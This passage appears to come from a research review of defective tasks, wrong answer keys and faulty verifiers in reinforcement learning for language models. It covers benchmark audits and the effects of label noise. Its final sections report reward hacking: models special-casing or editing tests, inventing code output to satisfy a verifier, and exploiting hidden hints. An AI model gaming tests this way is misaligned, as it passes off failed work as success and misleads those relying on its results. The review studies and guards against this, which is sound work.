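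By this rule, 26% of the passing fixes were wrong and another 37% were undetermined. The rule misses fixes that are merely incomplete. False positives made up 19% to 36% of passing fixes at every level of difficulty, so a task's pass rate does little to help find them.

Zhang and colleagues turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 audited tasks. These caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample from training. Training with them did not clearly change benchmark scores (last row of the training table), but the policy hardly learned to pass the new tests. In the two runs compared, it passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a policy that had never trained on them. The benchmark scores could also miss an improvement, because the benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong fixes.

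Stronger tests did help in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), though Zhang and colleagues point out that this result comes from single runs. Liu and colleagues started with 17,861 tasks from three collections, all of which had passed the usual check with the reference fix. An agent wrote plausible wrong fixes and ran them through the training tests. On 30% of the tasks, a wrong fix written from the issue alone earned full reward. They rejected 52.5% of the tasks because the tests were too loose or too strict for the issue, or aimed at something else. They kept 7,500, including 1,233 whose issues they had rewritten to state what the tests required. They added tests to 4,889 tasks whose original tests had been too loose. This changed far more of the training set than Zhang and colleagues' tests did, which may explain the different results.

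### Evidence from other coding sets

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, also found that low-quality tasks were much more common among those a model never solved. It used an agent to check whether each task's instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Training on the tasks that passed improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The agent was less reliable at judging whether the tests matched the instructions than whether the instructions were clear. Measured against human labels, its recall on matching rose from 79% to 87% when it was shown the reference fix, but its precision fell from 79% to 76%.

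OpenAI found similar defects in benchmarks, which developers generally check more carefully than training data. Three software engineers had reviewed each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material defects in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. One task came from a change that resolved three issues, and its tests covered all three although its description covered only one.

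The audit covered a selected group of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The other 362 tasks were not audited.

A task can be defective even if a model solves it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning referred to the later software release that introduced it. A teacher whose training data included the original fix can therefore pass a defective task, and a filter that relies on the teacher's success will keep that task.

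In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had previously recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a review by five engineers per task put the count at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so both counts leave out any defects the filter missed. Zhang and colleagues used a later version of SWE-bench Pro but acknowledge that both of their benchmarks may still contain errors.

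### Counts in mathematics and science

No audit of a mathematics or science set has compared never-solved and sometimes-solved questions in this way. But the available counts show that defects are common in some difficult sets and that the sets' developers had underestimated them.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level math problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before release, and Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) reported that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI estimated that further attempts would not raise this share above 70%. It allowed for errors in another 10% of the problems, which it considered a cautious figure, and concluded that the remaining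 20% were probably out of reach for models of the time.

Eight months later, an AI-assisted review had found errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of an original 350. Epoch AI doesn't report how many of these were unsolved, and some corrections may have been minor, so the 42% cannot simply replace the 10% in the earlier calculation. But the allowance for errors was clearly too small, and some problems that had looked too hard for any model may have been impossible to answer correctly.

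In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects. They could verify only 668 as originally written. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain because the available experts and evidence could not settle them. Some of the revised questions were already answerable, since the project also recorded faults in formatting and in worked solutions. On questions where the problem or reference answer had been wrong, eight models scored 30 to 40 points higher after revision. This supports the corrections, but it is not fully independent evidence, because reviewers had used model answers to help find errors and propose repairs.

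Zhai and Chen (2026), in *Teach Me After You Learn It*, reviewed the reasoning questions in SciKnowEval, a collection of undergraduate science questions. They corrected or removed 27% of the 720 physics training questions, but only about 2% of those in biology, chemistry and materials science. In some of the faulty questions, the option marked correct was a piece of the question text. They reviewed every question regardless of difficulty, so the 27% is a base rate. By Bayes' rule, the share should be higher among questions that a policy never solves, unless the policy often guesses the option wrongly marked correct.

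*RREDCoT* (2026) manually inspected a smaller mathematics set, *open-rs*, and found one group of questions that looked easy but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of them had wrong reference answers. Comparing how hard a question looks with how often models fail it may therefore be an easy way to choose questions for closer inspection.

### What each method can miss

| Method | What it finds well | What it can miss or get wrong |
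|---|---|---|
| Comparing the key with a strong model's answers | Wrong keys on questions the model can solve | Sound questions that are too hard for the model |
| Review by two models | Malformed questions and wrong keys | Mistakes that both models share |
| Running an alternative fix | Tests that reject correct work | Whether the alternative is a fair reading of the task |
| Running a counterexample | Wrong fixes that break existing behaviour | Incomplete fixes that break nothing |
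| Expert review | Ambiguity and gaps in the tests | Errors that appear only when someone solves the problem |
| Patterns across many models' answers | Questions that behave unlike the rest | Causes, which a person still has to establish |

The easiest way to look for broken questions is to compare a model's answers with the answer key, but a few failures are weak evidence that a question is broken. When Rastogi and colleagues gave their strong model four more attempts at the examination questions it had failed once, it matched the key on two fifths of them. Magistral's majority-answer check uses stronger evidence, flagging a question when most attempts agree on an answer other than the key.

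Even when the key is wrong, the model's answer is not a safe replacement. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes four reference answers in a new mathematics benchmark that their authors corrected during testing. Three of the corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answers, but the fourth matched neither the model's answer nor the old key.

Two models provide a better check if they make different mistakes. Zhai and Chen had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 review each question separately. If both chose the same option, that option became the answer key. If both found no valid option and derived the same answer, that answer replaced the marked option. If the models disagreed, Zhai and Chen dropped the question. This rule probably discards some sound questions that are hard enough to make the models disagree. People who checked 100 of the curated questions accepted 99.3% of the answers on average, but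 this check did not cover the dropped questions.

Agreement between models also depends on what they are judging. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude and GPT mostly agreed on which tasks had overly strict tests, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.50 when they judged whether a passing fix was wrong. Claude labelled 705 of the 1,854 fixes as wrong, and GPT labelled 1,088.

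Running code shows whether a test rejects a fix, but someone still has to judge whether the fix should have passed. One SWE-Gym issue described a function that mishandled arrays with no dimensions, and used a plain integer to illustrate the cause. The hidden test checked both. One model classified a fix for arrays alone as meeting all the issue's requirements, while the other classified it as leaving the cause in place. Zhang and colleagues recorded the verdict as contested.

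Human reviewers also miss defects, as the earlier reviews of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so reviewers may read an argument without solving the problem themselves. But in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers were better than agents at noticing missing tests. Engineers named missing tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for agents.

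Statistical methods can help decide which questions people should review. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used patterns in the answers of many models to flag questions for experts to check. For example, a question is suspicious if strong models miss it more often than weak ones. The method found defective questions in GSM8K that an earlier revision of the benchmark had missed.

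A full audit of this kind is affordable for a small collection. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at $1.30 or more per task, or at least $2,900 for the 2,265 tasks, excluding the agent runs by the GPT models. Using only the initial ratings would be much cheaper. Claude's ratings alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%, but nobody has tested whether that is accurate enough to improve training.

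### Repairing instead of removing

Removing a defective question is simple, but it also discards whatever a model could have learned from it. How often a repair succeeds depends on the defect. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 147 faulty FrontierMath problems and removed the rest. In SWE-Gym, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the checks. The new text had to follow from the flagged assertions, reveal none of the solution and pass the whole audit again. Another 471 tasks could not be repaired, usually because no reasonable addition to the issue could justify the test's requirements.

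Changing the issue or question text is risky if nobody checks the result. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three language models revised questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The share with at least two detected writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the revisions introduced new flaws in 56% to 68% of the questions. An automated tool counted the flaws, which were in wording and design rather than in the answer keys. Even so, the result is a good reason to repeat the full audit on repaired questions.

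Repairing a question can also change its difficulty. Eleven tasks in Zhang and colleagues' original training set became so easy after repair that the starting model solved them in all eight attempts, which made them useless for GRPO. Developers therefore have to measure a repaired question's pass rate again before deciding where it belongs in training.

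## What do wrong labels do to training?

A wrong label is an incorrect reference answer. Audits miss some, so most training sets contain a few. The damage a wrong label does depends mainly on whether the policy ever gives the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues call labels that the policy does match active, and the rest inactive.

### One group of eight

Suppose the answer key for the bag question gives 1/2 instead of the correct 1/3. Five of eight rollouts end in 1/3, two in 2/3 and one in 1/2. Only the rollout that ends in 1/2 earns the reward.

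| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with the correct key | Advantage with the wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| 2/3 | 2 | −1.29 | −0.38 |
| 1/2 | 1 | −1.29 | +2.65 |

The update strongly reinforces the mistake of dividing the number of red balls by the number of blue balls. It also penalizes the five correct solutions exactly as much as the two that end in 2/3.

If the eighth rollout had also ended in 1/3, the group would have given plain GRPO no learning signal. So the same label can be inactive in one group and active in the next, and many labels that look inactive do affect training, but rarely.

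### Accuracy at different noise levels

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions and varied the share with wrong labels. For inactive noise, they replaced correct answers with strings that the model was very unlikely to write. For active noise, they used one of the model's wrong answers as the label after it had attempted the question. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 on the other tests.

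| Wrong labels | Correct labels left | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 560 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 400 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 240 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 80 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels did more harm at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. Nearly every affected group contains a match, which makes the active condition harsher than an ordinary wrong answer key. But the rewarded mistake can change between passes, which makes the condition milder in that respect, since an ordinary key always rewards the same mistake.

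Yang and colleagues describe inactive labels as a waste of rollouts, yet the mathematics score fell by more than 8 points as the share of these labels rose from 10% to 50%. The drop is consistent with wasted rollouts if training has a fixed length. The policy uses eight rollouts on each question with an inactive label and learns nothing from them, so it has learned less by the end.

The loss of correct labels cannot fully explain the fall in score. The score was about the same with 80 correct labels as with 400. A separate run on 4,000 questions, half of them with inactive labels, had about 2,000 correct labels but scored 40.5, while the run with 720 correct labels scored 44.5.

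Other causes are possible. When half the groups in a batch provide no training signal, the update averages over fewer questions, so its direction is noisier. Yang and colleagues also used a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which still applies when every rollout in a group fails. These groups therefore pull the policy slightly back towards the starting model.

Some of the fall may also be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues changed one setting of their correction method in small steps, the average rose from 40.2 to 44.9 and then fell to 39.4, a swing almost as large as the drop between 10% and 30% noise. They don't report a run with every label correct, or a longer run to test whether the model catches up. Their results are good evidence that inactive labels can lower accuracy in a run of ordinary length, but not that they teach the model anything false.

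### Why one wrong label does little by itself

In the same experiments, accuracy on mislabelled questions at first rose about as fast as on correctly labelled ones. Yang and colleagues explain this by the parameters that all questions share, since learning to solve one problem also helps with others. In their theory, correct answers gain on wrong labels early in training if the share of active wrong labels stays below

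γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here γ measures how strongly learning a correct answer on one question raises the probability of the correct answer on another, and G_c and G_n are the average advantage sizes on clean and mislabelled questions. If G_c and G_n are equal, the limit is one third when γ is 0.5 and one half when γ is 1.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared updates based on correct answers with updates that used the policy's most common answer to each question as the label. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the whole batch still raised the expected chance of a correct answer on 82% of them. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own rollouts accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

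Wrong labels matter mostly through their combined effect. If they push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out in a big enough batch, but if they share a direction, the effects add up. Wilson and colleagues prove that flipping each reward at random with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. With 30% of rewards flipped, the update is 40% of its normal size. Their measurements agreed with the proof. When they instead flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, again 30% in total, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

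By this reasoning, scattered copying errors in a large dataset should do little harm. An annotator who makes the same mistake in hundreds of answers could do much more harm. Repeating a question is also a risk, because small errors in the same direction add up. Wilson and colleagues found the two kinds of update equivalent at every checkpoint they examined, yet the model trained on correct answers still finished ahead. Their comparison excludes questions that every rollout got wrong, because correct labels produce no update on them.

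### The dispute over robustness

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect labels gained up to 24 points on MATH-500 and finished within 5 points of the same model trained on correct ones. This suggested that label quality hardly mattered. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang re-examined the supposedly incorrect labels and found that many were correct.

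The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a program had marked wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were actually correct. Some questions had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the program failed to recognize an equivalent form of the correct answer. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, then compared the supposed errors with that list using a program and a second model. They removed 16.4% of the labels and kept 12,769 questions. A manual check of 100 of the second model's final judgements found no mistakes.

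When trained on labels that really were wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on clean data, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, which makes sense because the wrong labels were mistakes the model already tended to make.

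Random labels did even more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and stopped training after two passes because the model was collapsing. It finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. A model seldom hits a random number, so most of these labels would have been inactive in any given group. But Yang and colleagues' model kept most of its gains with 90% of its labels inactive, probably because those labels were strings the model would almost never write, while a number such as 12 sometimes matches by luck. In a group of 16, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87. If most of the matches come from guesses, the errors push the model in the same direction, toward guessing, and there were no correct labels to counteract this.

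Zhu and Kang then mixed correct and wrong labels in equal parts. Five modified training algorithms all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data, and none beat plain GRPO trained on the noisy data by more than 2 points on every benchmark. One of the five corrects for noise and was given the true noise rate. Another was *DAPO*, whose dynamic sampling discards groups with no success, which removes inactive labels from the batch. But the wrong labels here were the model's own errors, so many would have been active.

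They also tested real human errors in the task of turning English questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 (62%) of 600 training questions sampled from the BIRD dataset. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original sample than after training on the corrected one.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion for some models. They replaced the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer on up to 90% of about 2,000 questions. With 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once 50% were wrong.

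| Study | Model and subject | Wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | The model's own errors, on every question | 8.5 to 10.0 points below clean data |
| Zhu and Kang | Same | Random numbers, on every question | Worse than before training |
| Zhu and Kang | Five large models, database queries | Human errors, on 62% of questions | 5.7 to 12.1 points below corrected data |
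| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen, mathematics and science | The model's most frequent error | Gains hold up to 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama on the same subjects, Qwen on graph puzzles | Same | Decline from 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | Errors from the current rollouts | Worse than before training at 90% |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as robust. Zhu and Kang compare the model with one trained on clean data, and they find a loss of about 1.5 points even with 10% wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues focus on whether the model keeps most of its improvement. A model that gains 30 points with clean labels and 26 with noisy ones is robust by the second standard but not by the first.

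Qwen's mathematics models also need very few correct labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 from training on eight questions, and at that stage a run with 2,048 questions did no better on average. A set of 2,048 questions with 70% of its labels wrong still has more than 600 correct ones. Llama models needed at least 512 questions to improve meaningfully.

Much of a Qwen model's improvement may not come from the labels. Rewarding any boxed answer, whether or not it is correct, improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) considers two other explanations for gains from random rewards. The model may have seen similar test problems in earlier training, and GRPO's limit on the size of updates may make the model more certain of what it already tends to write. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained another model on strings of random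 tokens with coin-toss rewards. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. Improvement over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that training can cope with wrong labels, and a run on clean data is a much better comparison.

Rahman and colleagues link the difference between model families to how they reason. On mathematics, Llama's correct answers during training more often came with reasoning that did not support them. Its training reward also rose almost equally fast regardless of the share of wrong labels, so it seems to have memorized the answers, right or wrong. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, followed by supervised training on worked reasoning. After both steps, the model could learn with 70% of labels wrong, but the supervised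 training alone was not enough.

We can learn little from their experiment about never-solved questions, since they kept only those that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts before training. The model could therefore already produce a correct answer to each question, and learning from clean questions could make that answer more common. If the model never answers a question correctly, clean questions may take much longer to help, or may not help at all.

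### Random and systematic verifier errors

Theories of verifier error cover wrong labels as well as faulty comparisons and tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier by two rates, the share of correct attempts it rejects (false negatives) and the share of wrong attempts it accepts (false positives), and combine them in one number:

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

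J is the average reward for a correct attempt minus the average reward for a wrong one. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct attempts and accepts 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. In a theoretical model of GRPO, correct answers come to dominate whenever J is above zero, so verifier errors only slow learning. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate. In a test of this prediction, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on Python problems with artificial verifier errors, and its accuracy rose when J was above about zero and fell when it was below.

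A wrong key rejects every correct attempt, so on that question the false-negative rate is 1 and J equals minus the false-positive rate. J is therefore zero for an inactive label, which has no effect on training, and negative for an active one, where training on that question alone would make the policy worse at it. The average J across the pool can still be positive. If half the keys are wrong and 40% of the wrong attempts on those questions match the key, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3. This average is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes that errors do not depend on the question.

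Experiments with random errors broadly fit the theory. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems with fresh random errors in each pass. Accuracy stayed within about 1 point of the clean run at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment that reversed all the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. With 50% of questions reversed, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

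The kind of error also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for the clean run.

The theory is least reliable for systematic errors, which depend on what the response looks like. A policy can learn to cause or avoid these errors, which it cannot do with random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to a perfect verifier for long sums with decimals. Training without these errors raised their models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

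Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to repeat certain English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

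False positives had much more varied effects. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the correct sum, nearly every rollout soon earned the reward, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%. With the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code and then invent the code's output. The effect depended on how often the model used the word at the start and whether responses containing it tended to be correct. The error rate at the start of training predicted the final result poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct sum gave fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but the final result was worse.

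Natural false positives can do much less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 Python tasks, using either each task's original tests (about three) or a larger set (about 105). With the original tests, the main model's reward during training was 8.4 points higher because some wrong programs passed. But after 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The model had produced the same kinds of wrong program before training, and they did not become more common. The result might differ with a longer run or a more capable model.

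A wrong key rejects all correct answers. Weak tests are less dangerous because they normally still accept correct programs, so J stays positive. Overly strict tests, like many of those in the SWE-Gym audit, fall between the two because they reject only some correct fixes.

### Letting the policy correct the label

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Online Label Refinement (OLR), uses the policy's own answers to replace suspect labels during training. It works in four steps.

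1. For the first five passes through the data, train on the original labels. After each group of rollouts, record the most common answer and its share of the group.
2. From then on, fit a straight line to those shares and check whether they rise by more than 0.05 per pass.
3. Check that the current most common answer is also the one that has led most often so far.
4. If both conditions hold, use that answer as the label for the next update. Otherwise use the original label.

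Suppose the answer key wrongly gives 1/2 for the bag question, and over six passes the policy answers 1/3 in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of its eight rollouts. The share of rollouts answering 1/3 rises by about 0.10 per pass, and 1/3 is the most common answer in every pass, so OLR replaces 1/2 with 1/3. Six rollouts in the last group now earn the reward they would have missed under the wrong key. OLR takes almost no extra computation because the rollouts already exist.

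With 50% wrong labels, OLR raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 under inactive noise and from 35.5 to 41.9 under active noise. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. Ignoring the labels and training on majority answers from the start gave only 36.9, so the labels were still useful even when half of them were wrong.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Under active noise, waiting 2, 4, 6 or 8 passes before the first replacement gave scores of 37.1, 41.9, 37.1 and 36.3, so only one setting produced a large improvement. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, OLR added 0.3 points under inactive noise and 1.2 under active noise. The gains for a Llama-based model were similarly small.

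OLR can also keep a wrong label, because rewarding an answer can itself raise that answer's share. If the wrong label is 1/2 and training on it makes the policy answer 1/2 more and more often, 1/2 becomes the steady, rising majority answer and OLR keeps it as the label.

OLR can also replace a correct key when the question is hard. Suppose a question asks for the probability that two balls drawn without replacement are both red. The key correctly gives 11/105, but the policy always calculates as if the first ball were put back, and it answers 1/9 more and more often. No rollout matches the key, so nothing in the group corrects the mistake, and OLR would then replace the right answer with the wrong one. Yang and colleagues assume that the policy can sometimes produce the correct answer, and they exclude other questions from the method's scope. OLR therefore suits questions that only appear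 unsolved because of a bad key, and is risky for those the policy really cannot solve. If a question has no valid answer, any replacement is wrong.

The size of the majority matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took 64 samples per problem and found that very common answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unreliable. OLR sets no minimum share, so an answer given by three rollouts in eight can replace the label if its share is rising.

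Mistakes of this kind can lead to more mistakes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained only on its own majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The accuracy of its labels had been falling before the collapse. Performance stayed stable when the researchers left out the questions with wrong majority answers, which suggests that those labels were the main cause. OLR is partly protected because it keeps the original label unless both conditions hold, but it doesn't independently check the answers it substitutes.

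### How penalties and hints can activate a wrong label

Under plain GRPO, an inactive wrong label has no effect on training, but two remedies for unsolved questions remove that protection. No study described here tested either remedy on questions with known wrong labels, so the rest of this argument is an inference from how the updates work.

A wrong label can make a whole group of correct rollouts fail, as when all eight end in 1/3 but the key gives 1/2. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, training there can at best reach a plateau, because the model gets no useful signal. If failures carry a flat penalty, however, such a group does change the policy, making all eight correct solutions less likely and shifting probability towards answers the group did not contain. Over very many groups these shifts would roughly cancel, because an occasional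 wrong answer would get the same penalty and push the policy back towards 1/3. But a question may come up only a few dozen times, so some of the shift can remain.

NAPO's uneven penalties may not cancel out, even on average. Its scores don't measure whether an answer is correct, and the rollout with the most uncertain opening gets an advantage of −1, compared with only −0.38 for a failed rollout in an ordinary group with one success. A correct solution with an uncertain opening could therefore get a larger penalty under a wrong answer key than a wrong solution normally gets under a correct one. Wrong keys and faulty tests also tend to be concentrated in the groups these methods penalize. In the SWE-Gym audit, about three quarters of the never-solved tasks were defective.

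Hints can turn an inactive wrong label into an active one. Suppose the policy never gives the key's wrong answer, 1/2, without help. If the worked solution contains the same error as the key, its first step might be to compare the 12 red balls with the 24 blue ones. With that step in the prompt, three of eight rollouts might follow it to 1/2 while the other five still reach 1/3. The rollouts that answer 1/2 get an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77, so training pushes the policy to follow the hint instead of its own correct reasoning.

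The rules for choosing hints would make this worse, because they count any answer that matches the key as a success. AdaBack searches for the hint length at which about half the rollouts match, which is also where GRPO's update is largest. MFC shortens the hint after each success and so gradually trains the policy to reach the wrong answer without a hint. POPE picks the shortest opening that leads to the reference answer at least once.

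Checking the answer key against the worked solution catches an error made in copying the answer into the key, but it misses a mistake in the solution if the key came from that solution. This applies to Gao and colleagues' dataset, where a model extracted the reference answers from published solutions.

A better precaution is to run Magistral's majority-answer check on the policy's unaided rollouts before applying a penalty or a hint, and to set aside any question where most rollouts agree on an answer other than the key until someone has checked it. This loses little training signal, since the question would have provided none under plain GRPO anyway.

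## Can impossible questions teach a model to cheat or to bluff?

When no honest attempt at a question can earn the reward, a model can earn it only by cheating or by luck. Suppose a programming task asks for a function that returns the probability of drawing a red ball, and one test expects 1/2 instead of 1/3 for 12 red balls and 24 blue ones. Seven of eight rollouts write a correct function and fail. The eighth adds a special case that returns 1/2 for exactly those numbers, and it passes. GRPO gives the cheating rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each honest one −0.38.

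Training reinforces the same trick less when the tests are correct. If four of eight attempts pass, three honest and one special-cased, all four get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the honest solutions along with the trick. Training can also raise the honest pass rate on a task with correct tests, but never on an impossible one.

If the verifier leaves no way to pass, an impossible task has no effect under plain GRPO. Mathematics is usually close to this case, because a program that only compares final answers leaves little to exploit beyond a lucky guess. A flaw in the comparison gives the model more to exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, made a verifier also accept any answer divisible by 5, and their model soon earned more reward than one trained with a sound verifier.

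A model learns to exploit a loophole faster when the loophole is easier to find. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers hid hints in mathematics questions and varied how hard the hints were to decode. With a direct hint, a 7-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Harder hints delayed this, but the model ended close to the full reward with every version. The researchers hypothesize that a model exploits a loophole when it is easier to find than the solution. A model cannot solve an impossible question, so any loophole it can find meets that condition.

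Coding pools can contain both impossible tasks and verifiers with loopholes. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that 9 of 154 hard programming problems had tests that rejected valid outputs or broke the problem's own rules. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 331 tasks from popular open benchmarks for coding agents, all with verifiers that models had exploited. Some developers look for such loopholes before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes an agent that attacks the prepared coding environments. The developers fixed what it found and repeated the process until it could no longer cheat in any environment. This also makes impossible tasks mostly harmless, as long as the policy does not become better than that agent at finding loopholes.

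### How models behave on impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by making programming tasks impossible. A language model alters the tests in two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other. The models being tested are told in the prompt to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

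GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single file. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others left them alone and wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

The rates depended heavily on the instructions and on what the model could do besides pass or fail.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
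|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop and report flawed tests | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Let the model end the task by flagging it | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Same | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Allow repeated submissions with feedback | Average of all models, conflicting SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models solved fewer of the original, sound tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still write code that special-cased them.

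*ImpossibleBench* tests models that have already been trained and does not train them further, so it cannot show whether training on impossible tasks teaches models to cheat. It also has no comparable cheating rate for solvable tasks, which a model may pass without cheating.

Other benchmarks do compare easier and harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) kept the available loopholes the same but made the honest solution harder, so that it typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions, but cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 tasks from large software projects and found that attempts to look up the answer were concentrated on the hardest. The models usually tried to solve the task first and began searching when they got stuck. However, Gui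 counts as cheating some searches of installed software that an engineer might make for honest reasons.

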